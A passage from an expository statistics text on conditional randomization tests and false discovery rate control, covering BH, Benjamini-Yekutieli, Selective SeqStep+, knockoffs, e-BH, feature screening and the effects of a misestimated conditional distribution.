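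If the mutation is null, half the responders have it, and the e-values average 1 both among responders and among the other patients. If the model is right, the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.086 per patient on average, so the product takes roughly 35 patients to reach 20. No other e-value grows faster on average when f is the true distribution.

The second way bets directly on the model's loss. A method from 2023 called the eCRT introduced this kind of bet, and Reyero-Lobo and colleagues study the version

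E = 1 + λ × (loss with X_j redrawn − loss with the real X_j),

where the loss lies between 0 and 1, and λ, also between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. Under the null hypothesis, the two losses are interchangeable, so the difference averages zero. This bet uses less information, but it can grow faster in practice because a prediction model rarely gives accurate densities. When the loss is turned into a rough density for the model-X e-value, the growth rates for a small average difference Δ between the losses are about

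Δ² / (2σ_0²) for the model-X e-value and Δ² / (2(σ_1² + Δ²)) for the bet on the loss,

where σ_0² is the variance of the loss with X_j redrawn and σ_1² is its variance with the real X_j. With Δ = 0.05, σ_0² = 0.25 and σ_1² = 0.20, the first needs about 600 samples to reach 20 and the second about 485. In a simulation by Reyero-Lobo and colleagues, the bet on the loss could also grow faster when the data were noisy. For strong signals, the model-X e-value has the advantage, because the bet on the loss can at most double the analyst's money on each sample.

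Both methods assume that the analyst knows the conditional distribution. They need no separate test set, because the analyst can bet on each new sample before adding it to the training data.

### Which test to use

The number of model fits usually determines which tests are feasible. The table is for 500 features and B = 4,999, and excludes the time for resampling and prediction.

| Test | Model fits | If a fit takes 1 second | If a fit takes 10 minutes |
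|---|---|---|---|
| Original CRT | 2.5 million | 29 days | 48 years |
| Distilled CRT | 500 | 8 minutes | 3.5 days |
| HRT | 1 | 1 second | 10 minutes |

The distilled CRT and the HRT are easy to split across many processors. The analyst should choose the test before seeing any p-values, because running five valid tests at the 5% level and keeping the smallest p-value can raise the type I error to as much as 25%.

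- **A few hundred samples and a fast model:** the distilled CRT is the best default, because it uses every row. The interaction version is worth its small cost if interactions are likely.
- **Thousands of features and a lasso that predicts well:** the distilled CRT with screening, reused lasso fits and directly calculated p-values. Rare binary features call for the saddlepoint version.
- **Thousands of samples and a slow model:** the HRT, because a test set of a thousand or more rows leaves plenty of power. Tower PCM is faster if the sample is large enough for its normal approximation.
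- **A few hundred samples and a slow model:** Semi-knockoffs, if the analyst accepts a guarantee that is less certain in practice. Otherwise the HRT, with about half the rows for testing.
- **One or a few features of special interest:** the original CRT, with a likelihood-based loss and the best model that the analyst can afford to refit B times.
- **Samples that arrive over time:** a sequential test, especially when each sample is expensive and stopping early would save money.

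## Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values

Most of these tests give one p-value per feature. BH turns the m p-values into a list of selected features as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest p-value with the threshold qk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Select the features with the k smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its threshold, select nothing.

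Suppose an analyst tests m = 10 features with a target FDR of q = 0.10:

| Rank k | p-value | Threshold | Meets its threshold | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.08 | no | no |
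| 9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | no | no |

The fifth-smallest p-value is the largest one that meets its threshold, so BH selects the five features with the smallest p-values. These include the fourth feature, even though its p-value is above its threshold. An analyst who started from the smallest p-value and stopped at the first one above its threshold would select only three features.

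The thresholds come from an estimate of the false discovery proportion. If the analyst selected every feature with a p-value of at most t, then on average at most mt null features would be selected. If R features are selected in total, mt/R is a cautious estimate of the share that are null. BH uses the largest cut-off t at which this estimate is at most q. For example, if m = 10 and five features have p-values of at most 0.05, the estimate at t = 0.05 is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

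The cut-off therefore depends on all the p-values. BH selects the feature with a p-value of 0.046 because four others have smaller p-values. If the other nine were all above 0.1, BH would select nothing. In the drug study, BH selected 38 of 873 features at q = 0.2, so the cut-off was 0.2 × 38/873, or about 0.0087.

### How many resamples BH needs

To select k features, BH needs k p-values at or below qk/m. Since no p-value can be smaller than 1/(B + 1), the analyst needs

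B ≥ m/(qk) − 1.

With 500 features and q = 0.10, this gives the earlier figure of 4,999 resamples for a single discovery, whose threshold is 0.0002. If 40 features have equally strong evidence, 124 resamples are enough. The analyst does not know k in advance, so the safe choice is 4,999, the number for k = 1.

That number of resamples is only a minimum. Suppose a lone feature would have a p-value of 0.0001, half the threshold, with unlimited resamples. With B = 4,999, BH selects it only if no resample reaches the observed statistic, which happens about 61% of the time. With B = 49,999, BH selects it if at most nine resamples reach the observed statistic, which happens about 97% of the time.

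Candès and colleagues avoided much of this computation by stopping early. If three or more of the first ten resamples gave a test statistic at least as large as the real column's, the final p-value would almost certainly be too large for BH to select the feature, so they computed no more resamples for it. Giving such features a p-value of 1 keeps the test valid, as it does when the analyst screens features for the distilled CRT. The stopping rule requires a guess at the final BH cut-off.

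They used these shortcuts to compare BH on CRT p-values with knockoffs. Each simulated data set had 400 samples, 600 correlated features and a binary response that depended on 40 of the features. Both methods kept the FDR near the 10% target, and the CRT had higher power. But the CRT took roughly three years of serial computing, while knockoffs took about six hours.

The three years cover 200 data sets at each signal strength, so one data set took less than a week. However, the team fixed the lasso penalty in advance by simulating from the true model, which an analyst with real data can't do. The comparison also predates the distilled CRT and the HRT, which avoid most of the model fits.

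### When the p-values depend on one another

BH keeps the FDR at or below q when the p-values are independent, and the proof is short. For a null feature j, let R_j be the number of features that BH would select if p_j were 0. BH selects feature j exactly when p_j ≤ qR_j/m, and the list then has R_j features, so feature j adds 1/R_j to the false discovery proportion. If p_j is independent of the other p-values, it is also independent of R_j. The average contribution of feature j is therefore at most (qR_j/m) × (1/R_j) = q/m. Adding this up over the m_0 null features gives

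FDR ≤ q × m_0/m.

Independence is stronger than necessary. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, restate a 2001 result by Benjamini and Yekutieli that gives the same bound under *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that a smaller p-value for a null feature never makes the other p-values tend to be larger. Formally, let A be a set of p-value vectors such that increasing any entries of a vector in A gives another vector in A. PRDS requires that, for every such A and each null feature j, the probability that the p-values fall in A, given p_j ≤ t, never decreases as t rises. Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *The Randomized BH* that this only needs to hold at the thresholds that BH uses.

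CRT p-values can violate both conditions, because the tests share the same response and the features are usually correlated. Suppose X_1 and X_2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the response Y is independent of both. A simple CRT statistic sums Y(X_1 − 0.9X_2) over the samples for the first feature and Y(X_2 − 0.9X_1) for the second. The two differences have a correlation of −0.9, because when X_1 is high given X_2, X_2 is usually low given X_1. With one-sided tests for positive effects, a small p-value for one feature tends to come with a large one for the other, which violates PRDS. With the usual two-sided tests, the two p-values tend to be small together, so false discoveries tend to come in pairs. With many features, the dependence among the p-values can be too complicated for either condition to hold.

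Without any condition on the dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli's bound is

FDR ≤ q × (m_0/m) × h_m, where h_m = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 10 features, h_m is about 2.93, and for 500 it is about 6.79. At q = 0.1, the bound for 500 features is therefore 0.68.

This bound is the best possible. Suppose all ten features are null and q = 0.1. In 10% of studies, exactly one randomly chosen feature has a p-value below 0.01, and in 5%, exactly two have p-values between 0.01 and 0.02. In general, in a share 0.1/k of studies, exactly k features have p-values between 0.01(k − 1) and 0.01k. All other p-values are above 0.1. Each feature's p-value is valid, since it falls in each of the ten intervals with probability (0.1/k) × (k/10) = 0.01. But every study with small p-values has just enough of them for BH to select them all, so BH makes false discoveries in 10% × 2.93, or about 29%, of studies.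 It's hard to imagine a data set in which CRT p-values behave like this.

The *Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* guards against even this case by running BH at level q/h_m. In the worked example, the thresholds shrink from 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, ... to 0.0034, 0.0068, 0.0102, .... The third p-value, 0.012, is now above its threshold, as are all the larger ones, so the procedure selects two features instead of five. It also takes more computing, since a lone discovery among 500 features needs about 34,000 resamples instead of 4,999. Candès and colleagues left it out of their simulations because its power was far too low to be competitive.

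Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *More powerful multiple testing under dependence via randomization*, make the correction slightly less severe by drawing one random number U between 0 and 1 and replacing k in the threshold by k/U, rounded down and capped at m. The FDR stays at or below q under any dependence, and the list is never shorter than before. In the example, the third feature makes the list whenever U is at most 0.75, but the fourth and fifth never do. Some scientists will dislike a list that depends on a random draw, although the resamples in a CRT already make its p-values somewhat random.

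### What simulations and recent theory add

In simulations, plain BH has generally worked well with CRT p-values. Li and Candès note that the papers on the HRT and the distilled CRT both found good FDR control but could not prove it. These simulations cover a limited range of designs, so they can't rule out a harmful kind of dependence among the p-values.

Most of the recent theory concerns test statistics that are jointly Gaussian. Statisticians had long conjectured that BH keeps the FDR at or below q for two-sided Gaussian tests with any correlations. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*. The violation is small, with an FDR just above 0.0104 at q = 0.01. In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) constructed cases in which the FDR divided by q grows without limit as q shrinks,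 although very slowly.

Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved a limit in the other direction. For two-sided tests, let u = 2.718 × q × m_0/m. If u is below 1, then

FDR ≤ u × (1 + log(1/u)),

whatever the number of features and the correlations. Only the statistics of the null features have to be jointly Gaussian. If all features are null, the bound is about 0.63 at q = 0.1 and 0.125 at q = 0.01.

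For most studies, the older Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is less demanding than Wei's bound. To guarantee an FDR of 0.1, Wei's bound requires running BH at about q = 0.0075, compared with 0.0147 for Benjamini-Yekutieli with 500 features. Wei's bound allows a higher level only above roughly 330,000 features. But it does imply that correlations among Gaussian tests cannot make BH steadily less reliable as the number of features grows.

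When the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure exceeds its target FDR q in realistic settings, the excess may be tiny. Wei calculated the FDR for 199 null tests with pairwise correlations of 0.09 and one relevant test correlated at −0.3 with each of them. With two-sided tests, the FDR was 0.994 times q at q = 0.05 and 1.003 times q at q = 0.005.

These theorems apply only roughly to the CRT. The distilled CRT's sums of residual products are approximately Gaussian in large samples, but lasso coefficients that are often exactly zero and the losses of most tree models are not. For these statistics, the evidence that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate still comes from simulations. A badly estimated conditional distribution can cause far more false positives than any of the known Gaussian counterexamples.

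Barber and Samworth studied p-values that are valid only on average. Some null features can have p-values that are a little too small, as long as the expected number of null p-values at or below t is at most mt for every t. A sampler that is slightly wrong in different ways for different features might produce such p-values. If they are independent, the FDR of BH is at most 1.93q and can reach 7q/6. Under PRDS, BH controls the FDR at q for ordinary p-values, but for these p-values the FDR can reach at least 3/8 of qh_m, or about 0.25 for 500 features at q = 0.1.

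### Selective SeqStep+

Li and Candès avoid tiny p-values by using a different selection rule, *Selective SeqStep+*. It uses only whether each p-value is at or below a fixed cut-off c, together with an ordering of the features:

1. Put the features in an order that does not depend on the p-values, with the most promising features first.
2. For each k, count the p-values at or below c among the first k features (S) and those above c (L).
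3. Find the largest k for which (1 + L)/S ≤ q(1 − c)/c.
4. Among the first k features, select those with p-values at or below c.

With c = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side in step 3 is 0.9. A null feature's p-value is about nine times as likely to be above 0.1 as below it, so L/9 estimates how many of the S small p-values belong to null features. If (1 + L)/S is at most 0.9, the estimated false discovery proportion is at most 0.1.

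The ordering of the p-values has a large effect on power. In the worked example, five p-values are at or below 0.1 and five are above it. If all five small ones come first, the largest suitable k is 8, where the ratio is (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8, and the rule selects all five features. If four of the large ones come first, followed by the five small ones, the ratio never falls below 1 and the rule selects nothing.

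With c = 0.1, each feature needs only nine resamples, because the real column gets a p-value of 0.1 when it beats all nine. For 500 features, that means 4,500 resamples instead of about 2.5 million. Nine extra columns are also few enough to use the shortcut described earlier, fitting a single model on the real column and all its resamples. In a linear simulation with 300 samples and 300 features, this cut the average computing time from 694 to 89 seconds.

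Ordering the features by their p-values can produce many false discoveries. With 500 null features and c = q = 0.1, about 50 p-values fall below 0.1 by chance. Sorting puts them all at the front, and the rule selects about 50 false discoveries. Computing the ordering on one part of the data and the p-values on another avoids this problem, but Li and Candès prefer to use all the data for both. They score each feature by the largest importance among its real column and nine resamples. This score does not depend on which of the ten columns is real, so for a null feature it is independent of that feature's p-value. It may still depend on the p-values of other features, so there is no proof of FDR control, but the FDR stayed near the target in their simulations.

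Even with a fixed ordering, dependence among the p-values can raise the FDR. Suppose that, given which other p-values are at or below c, every null feature has a probability of at most c + δ of being at or below c, except in a share ε of cases. Then Li and Candès prove that

FDR ≤ q × (c + δ)/c × (1 − c)/(1 − c − δ) + ε.

They worked out two examples with q = 0.1 and c = 0.3, using features correlated only within small blocks. With the absolute correlation between feature and response as the CRT statistic, δ was 0.0893 and ε was 0.002, which gives a bound of 0.151. With the absolute coefficient from a regression on the features in the same block, the bound was 0.168. The values of δ and ε come from 500 simulated samples, so the bounds are estimates.

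If the null p-values are exchangeable given the others, the FDR is at most q + c(1 − q), which is 0.19 for c = q = 0.1. Under arbitrary dependence, the bound is larger by a factor of up to log m, so with 500 features and the same c and q it exceeds 1.

In simulations, the method had more power than knockoffs with 20 relevant features, and similar power on larger data sets with 50. On the breast cancer data, it selected more genes on average than the distilled CRT, the HRT or knockoffs. Five genes were selected in at least 95% of 100 runs, but others were selected less often, such as CTNNA1 at 58%. Li and Candès cite other studies that link all the frequently selected genes to cancer. This is weak support, since some of those studies concern colorectal or cervical cancer, and the 164 genes in the data set were not a random sample of the genome.

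### Knockoffs

*Knockoffs* avoid p-values altogether and come with a guarantee that holds for any dependence among the features. Instead of redrawing one column many times, the analyst creates one synthetic copy of every column at once. The copies must satisfy two conditions. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 2m columns unchanged, and the analyst must create the copies without using the response. The procedure then works as follows:

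1. Fit a model, such as a lasso, to the features and their copies together.
2. For each feature, compute W_j, the absolute coefficient of the feature minus the absolute coefficient of its copy.
3. Find the smallest t > 0 for which (1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) is at most q.
4. Select every feature with W_j ≥ t. If no t is suitable, select nothing.

A null feature and its copy are interchangeable, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that these signs are independent across null features, even when the features are strongly correlated. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values belong to null features. If the analyst knows the features' distribution, the FDR is at most q for any n, m and response.

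Knockoffs require fitting the model only once, so they scale to much larger problems than the original CRT. Candès and colleagues ran them on 71,145 genetic variants for Crohn's disease in about six hours of serial computing. For BH to select just one of these variants, the original CRT would need at least 711,449 resamples per variant, or about 50 billion model fits in total.

Knockoffs cannot select just a few features. Even if no feature has a large negative W_j, the ratio in step 3 is 1/R, where R is the number of features selected, so R must be at least 10 when q = 0.1. This explains why knockoffs selected either no genes or at least ten in the earlier breast cancer result. BH can select a single feature, and Selective SeqStep+ with c = q = 0.1 can select as few as two. Barber and Candès, who introduced both knockoffs and Selective SeqStep+ in 2015, showed that knockoffs are a special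 case of Selective SeqStep+ with c = 0.5, which effectively gives each feature a p-value of either 1/2 or 1. Deng and Fu write knockoffs as a randomized version of BH.

Producing the copies is usually harder than sampling one feature given the others, because the copies must have the right joint distribution with each other and with the original features. For Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, the copies also have covariance Σ, and the covariance between a feature and another feature's copy equals the covariance between the two originals. The analyst can choose only how strongly each feature correlates with its own copy, and a lower correlation is better for power. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and the analyst uses the same feature-copy correlation for both, that correlation must be at least 0.8. If the two features have a correlation of 0.99, it must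 be at least 0.98, which makes the features hard to distinguish from their copies.

The Gaussian version doesn't always need data on individual people. In *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) run a form of knockoffs using an outside estimate of Σ and published correlations between each variant and the response. Genetic studies often publish only such summaries to protect privacy.

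### E-values and the e-BH rule

The sequential tests described earlier produce e-values. A modified BH rule for e-values, the *e-BH procedure*, controls the FDR under any dependence among them. It sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(qk), and selects the features with the k largest e-values.

If e-BH selects k features, each has an e-value of at least m/(qk). A selected null feature adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, and 1/k is at most q/m times its e-value. A null feature's e-value averages at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most q × m_0/m, where m_0 is the number of null features. This bound holds however the e-values depend on one another, so all the features can share the same data and the same model.

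With 500 features and q = 0.1, a feature that is the only discovery needs an e-value of 5,000. In the earlier example of a mutation that affects how patients respond to a drug, the product of the e-values grew by a factor of e^0.086 per patient on average. It would reach 5,000 after about 100 patients, compared with 35 patients for a single test at the 5% level. If 40 features have equally strong evidence, each needs an e-value of 125, which takes about 56 patients.

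The protection against dependence usually reduces power. For a standard normal statistic Z, Xu and Ramdas give the e-value exp(λZ − λ²/2), where the analyst chooses λ > 0 in advance. If Z turns out to be 2, the best choice of λ gives an e-value of 7.4. Using this e-value in e-BH is equivalent to using a p-value of 1/7.4 = 0.135 in BH, whereas the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.023. Xu and Ramdas recover some of the lost power by running BH on U divided by each e-value, where U is the same random number as before. This never selects fewer features than e-BH and keeps the same guarantee.

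The table compares the methods for 500 features and q = 0.1, assuming the conditional distribution is accurate. The last column gives the proven limit on the FDR when the p-values or e-values may depend on one another.

| Method | Resamples per feature for the shortest list | Shortest possible list | Proven limit on the FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 4,999 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | about 34,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
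| Selective SeqStep+, c = 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 0.19 if the null p-values are exchangeable and the order is fixed |
| Knockoffs | 1 joint copy | 10 | 0.1 |
| e-BH with bets on the loss | 1 for each new sample | 1 | 0.1 |

BH is a reasonable default for exploratory work with CRT p-values, since simulations support it and its worst case is very artificial. A scientist who needs a proven limit on the false discovery rate can use knockoffs when at least ten discoveries are likely, or e-BH when the evidence arrives over time. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction suits studies with a few very strong effects.

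### Screening features before testing

With thousands of features, analysts often want to discard the unpromising ones before running computationally intensive tests. Screening can also raise power, because BH's thresholds are less strict when m is smaller. Whether the procedure still controls the false discovery rate depends on which data the screen uses and how the analyst handles the discarded features.

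The common mistake is to screen and test features on the same data, then run BH without accounting for the discarded features. Suppose all 500 features are null and independent, and the analyst keeps the 50 most strongly associated with the response, which also have the 50 smallest CRT p-values. With m = 50 and a target FDR of 10%, BH selects at least one feature if the smallest p-value is at most 0.1/50 = 0.002. The smallest of 500 null p-values is below 0.002 with probability 63%, and every selection is false, so the FDR is at least 63% instead of 10%.

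The screen for the distilled CRT avoids this mistake because each discarded feature gets a p-value of 1 and still counts towards m = 500 in BH. Screening therefore saves computing time without relaxing the thresholds.

To relax the thresholds, the analyst has to screen features on data not used for testing. The HRT already has training rows that can be used for this. If the analyst uses them to choose 50 of 500 features and tests only those 50, BH can use m = 50, and a lone discovery needs 499 resamples instead of 4,999. Suppose a relevant feature's statistic is Gaussian and on average three standard deviations above its null mean. Its probability of meeting the lone-discovery threshold is 55% when m = 50 and 29% when m = 500. However, the screen may discard relevant features, which the test can't recover.

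Screening on the features alone is also safe, because it does not use the response. An analyst might drop mutations that appear in fewer than five samples, since a test would have little power to detect their effects.

In every case, the analyst should test X_j given all the other features, including the discarded ones. In the earlier example, two genes had a correlation of 0.6 and only the first affected the response. If the analyst removes the first gene from the data, the second becomes informative given the remaining features. Selecting the second gene is then correct for the reduced data set, but it is a false discovery for the original question, which conditions on the first gene.

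Candès and colleagues grouped the 377,749 variants in their Crohn's disease data into 71,145 clusters of correlated neighbours. On a random 20% of the 4,913 people, they tested each variant's association with the disease and kept the most strongly associated one in each cluster as its representative. They based the final selection on the other 80%. Testing each representative given only the other representatives changes the hypothesis somewhat, and they treat the result as a statement about clusters.

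They kept the 20% in the analysis and set each knockoff copy equal to the real variant for those people. These rows can't help distinguish a feature from its copy, but they still make the fitted model more accurate. The same approach works for the CRT if the analyst redraws X_j only in the rows that the screen did not use and keeps the real values in the rest. The real column and the resamples are still exchangeable, so the p-value is valid, and the statistic can use a model fitted on every row.

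## What goes wrong when the conditional distribution is estimated badly

Every guarantee so far assumes that the computer draws each feature from its true conditional distribution. Most analysts have to estimate that distribution, and a poor estimate can make the p-values of null features too small. Switching to a different kind of test does not remove the problem, because every test of conditional independence requires some assumption.

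### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that for continuous data, if a test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most 5% whatever the joint distribution of the feature, the response and the other features, then it also rejects every false null hypothesis with probability at most 5%. Such a test is no more powerful than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds for every sample size n, even if all the variables are bounded.

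The proof hides the feature inside another one. Suppose a row has X = 0.58 and another feature Z = 0.7312, and that X matters for the response. Changing Z to 0.731258 stores X in its last two digits, so X adds no information once the new Z is known and becomes null. Z has moved by less than 0.0001, and hiding the digits further along makes the change as small as one likes. A test that usually rejects on the original data will therefore usually reject on the altered data too, where rejecting is a type I error, so its power can't exceed its type I error rate. Shah and Peters use binary digits and add a little noise so that the new variables are still continuous.

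The trick fails if Z takes only a few values, because shuffling X among observations with the same Z is then valid. It also does not affect tests of ordinary independence.

To get any power, the analyst has to rule out some null distributions in advance. The CRT rules out those in which X_j given X_-j differs from the assumed distribution. An analyst who estimates this conditional distribution also rules out nulls in which the sampler can't learn it. In the example with hidden digits, a typical sampler would predict X from the leading digits of Z and draw values with far too much spread, so the CRT would probably falsely reject. Real features rarely encode each other this way, but the theorem means that data alone can never justify a sampler, so the analyst also needs some knowledge of how the features behave.

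### The total variation bound

Let Q* be the true distribution of the whole column X_j, all n values together, given the other features. Let Q be the distribution from which the computer draws the resamples. Let d(Q*, Q) be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. An event here can involve the whole column, such as "more than 60 of the 100 values are positive". Berrett and colleagues proved that for a null feature

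P(p ≤ a) ≤ a + d(Q*, Q),

where the probability is for fixed values of the response and the other features. The proof takes two steps. If the real column came from Q, it would be exchangeable with the resamples, and the event p ≤ a would have probability at most a. The real column comes from Q* instead, which changes the probability of any event by at most d. The argument requires the analyst to fit the sampler and choose the statistic without using the tested column or the response.

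A simple case shows how the distance depends on n. Let X be the feature under test and Z the only other feature, with Z standard normal. Given Z, the true distribution of X is normal with mean Z and variance 1. The sampler uses mean 0.9Z and the right variance. For one row, the distance is about 0.03 on average, so a single value of X says almost nothing about which distribution produced it. For n rows, the two distributions are normal with centres about 0.1√n apart, and the distance is 2Φ(0.05√n) − 1:

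| Rows n | Distance over all n rows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | nearly 1 |

The sampler is equally wrong in every line of the table. More labelled rows make the test's error worse because each row adds a little evidence that the real column differs from the resamples. The test cannot distinguish a difference caused by the response from one caused by the sampler.

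Berrett and colleagues also showed that the bound is the best possible as B grows, if the statistic and the level are the worst-case ones. Here the worst-case statistic is the sum of X times Z, which ignores the response. With 100 rows and a level of 31%, the test rejects 69% of the time, which is 38 points above the level and the full excess the bound allows. At the usual 5% level, it rejects about 26% of the time.

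The analyst can keep the distance small by fitting the sampler on unlabelled rows. Berrett and colleagues consider a conditional distribution with k unknown parameters, fitted on N unlabelled rows. The distance is then of order √(nk/N), so N has to be much larger than nk. When k is smaller than n, this is a milder requirement than the earlier rule of thumb that N should exceed n². For n = 500 and k = 20, nk is 10,000, while n² is 250,000. The rule of thumb came from adding up the distances for single rows, but for well-behaved parametric models the combined error grows like √n instead of n.

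If the analyst has only as many rows for the sampler as for the test, the ratio nk/N equals k, however large n is. With normal errors of known variance, the distance then averages about 0.30 for one unknown coefficient and about 0.97 for 20. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the expected distance may not approach zero even with unlimited data.

### How the error reaches the p-value

The actual type I error depends on the statistic and the response. In the example, let Y be Z plus standard normal noise, so X is null. The statistic is the sum of X times Y, and the test is one-sided at the 5% level.

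With 100 rows, the sum of Z times Y is about 100 and the sum of Y² is about 200. Given Y and Z, the resampled sums therefore have mean 0.9 × 100 = 90 and standard deviation √200 ≈ 14.1. The test rejects when the real sum exceeds 90 + 1.645 × 14.1 ≈ 113. But the real sum has mean 100 and the same standard deviation, so it exceeds 113 about 17% of the time. The same steps for 1,000 rows give 72%:

| n | Mean of the resampled sums | Mean of the real sum | Standard deviation | Type I error | Excess over 5% | Excess the bound allows |
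|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 14.1 | 17% | 12 points | 38 points |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 72% | 67 points | 89 points |

As with shuffling, the gap between the two means grows faster with n than the standard deviation does. A slope that is wrong by 0.1 produces almost the same gap as a relevant feature with a coefficient of 0.1 would under a perfect sampler, so the test can't reliably distinguish the error from a real effect.

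This example is a special case of a calculation in Niu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing*. They let the slope of the sampler be too small by a fraction c/√n, which is optimistic for a penalized regression on n rows. With a true slope of 1 in both relationships, the type I error settles at

1 − Φ(1.645 − c/√2).

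For c = 1, the error rate is 17% at every large n. The sampler improves as n grows, but only fast enough to offset the test's growing sensitivity. The error rate approaches 100% as c grows.

### Double robustness

The sum of X times Y fails because Y still depends on Z. The distilled CRT removes that dependence by replacing Y with the residual r. In the example, if the analyst regresses Y on Z by least squares, the sum of Z times r is exactly zero, so the sampler's error of 0.1Z drops out of the sum of X times r and the type I error returns to 5%.

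An imperfect regression removes only part of the problem. In the next table, the analyst predicts Y from Z with a fixed slope, which should be 1, while the sampler keeps its wrong slope of 0.9:

| Slope for predicting Y | Type I error, n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 17% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 41% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 9% | 26% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

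The pattern follows from multiplying out the residuals. The residual of X is noise plus the sampler's error in the mean of X, and the residual of Y is noise plus the regression's error in the mean of Y. For a null feature, the three of the four terms in their product that contain noise average to zero over the rows. The fourth term is the product of the two errors, and it doesn't average to zero if both errors depend on Z in a similar way. With n rows and noise of variance 1, it shifts the statistic by roughly √n times the average product of the errors, measured in standard deviations of the statistic. With errors of 0.1Z in both models and 1,000 rows, the shift is about 31.6 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations.

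This is the *double robustness* of the distilled CRT, and it also works the other way round: an accurate model of the feature can make up for a mediocre model of the response. Niu and colleagues proved it for the distilled CRT with both models fitted on the test rows. The conditions are:

- The product of the two root-mean-square errors must shrink faster than 1/√n.
- Each error must itself shrink to zero, including when the analyst weights the rows by the noise variance of the other variable.
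- The sampler's estimate of the variance must approach the truth.

Errors that each shrink faster than n^(−1/4) satisfy the first condition. For n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01. Two regressions with k coefficients each typically have mean squared errors near k/n, so the condition holds when k is well below √n, which is about 22 for n = 500. With more features than that, the analyst needs additional structure. Shah and Peters note that the lasso is accurate enough, under suitable conditions, when both relationships are linear and involve few features. Without such structure, at least one of the two relationships must be very smooth, which under their condition means about d/2 derivatives for d other features, or five for ten features.

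The variance condition matters because a sampler with the right mean can still produce resampled statistics that vary too little. In an example from Shah and Peters, X is Z times one standard normal variable and Y is Z times another, independent one. X is null and its mean given Z is zero, but it varies much more when Z is far from zero. Suppose the sampler ignores Z and draws X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is the right variance on average. The real sum of X times Y then has three times the variance of the resampled sums, because the fourth moment of Z is 3. A two-sided 5% test rejects about 26% of the time in large samples.

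Niu and colleagues confirmed that the response model matters in a simulation with 1,600 rows, 400 other features and only five nonzero coefficients in each model. They estimated the mean of X with a cross-validated lasso. When they made no adjustment to Y, the type I error rose far above the target as the coefficients grew. When they also used a lasso for Y, the error fell nearly to the target.

They also argue that many earlier simulations made model-X methods look safer than they are. Testing is hard when the other features create a strong association between X and Y, and in many published designs that association was weak. The simulations of Berrett and colleagues seem to have this weakness. With 50 labelled rows and 20 other features, the type I error was very close to 5% once the sampler had more than 50 unlabelled rows, although the bound allows an excess of about 50 percentage points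 even with 500. But the other features explain only about 5% of the variance of the response in their design, so an inaccurate sampler could do little to inflate the error.

### The generalized covariance measure

If both models are accurate, the analyst may not need a sampler at all. The *generalized covariance measure* (GCM) of Shah and Peters is the statistic that Ai and Niu combined with shuffling. The analyst regresses X_j and Y separately on X_-j, with any method, and multiplies the two residuals in each row to get R_1, …, R_n. The statistic is

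T = √n × (mean of the R_i) / (standard deviation of the R_i),

and the analyst compares |T| with the standard normal distribution. Under the null hypothesis, T is approximately standard normal if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which is the same rate as for the distilled CRT. The denominator of T is the spread of the products themselves, so the test handles the example with changing variance correctly. An ordinary test of partial correlation divides by the product of the two residual standard deviations and fails there.

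Niu and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, the distilled CRT and the GCM make the same decision with probability approaching 1 for null features and for weak effects. The distilled CRT's resampling distribution becomes normal as n grows, so its thousands of draws only approximate the normal distribution that the GCM uses directly. In small samples, or with a discrete response, the distilled CRT sometimes controlled the type I error somewhat better than the GCM but had somewhat lower power.

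Like the distilled CRT, the GCM misses interactions whose effects cancel on average. But Niu and colleagues proved that no valid test has more power than the GCM in large samples against alternatives without interactions.

The HRT has a similar double robustness, at least in the simple case above. Suppose a trained model gives X a small positive weight, its average prediction given Z has a slope of 0.9 instead of 1, and the sampler's slope is also 0.9. With squared error loss, the real loss is about 0.01√h standard deviations below the mean of the resampled losses, where h is the number of test rows. The distilled CRT has the same shift, with n in place of h.

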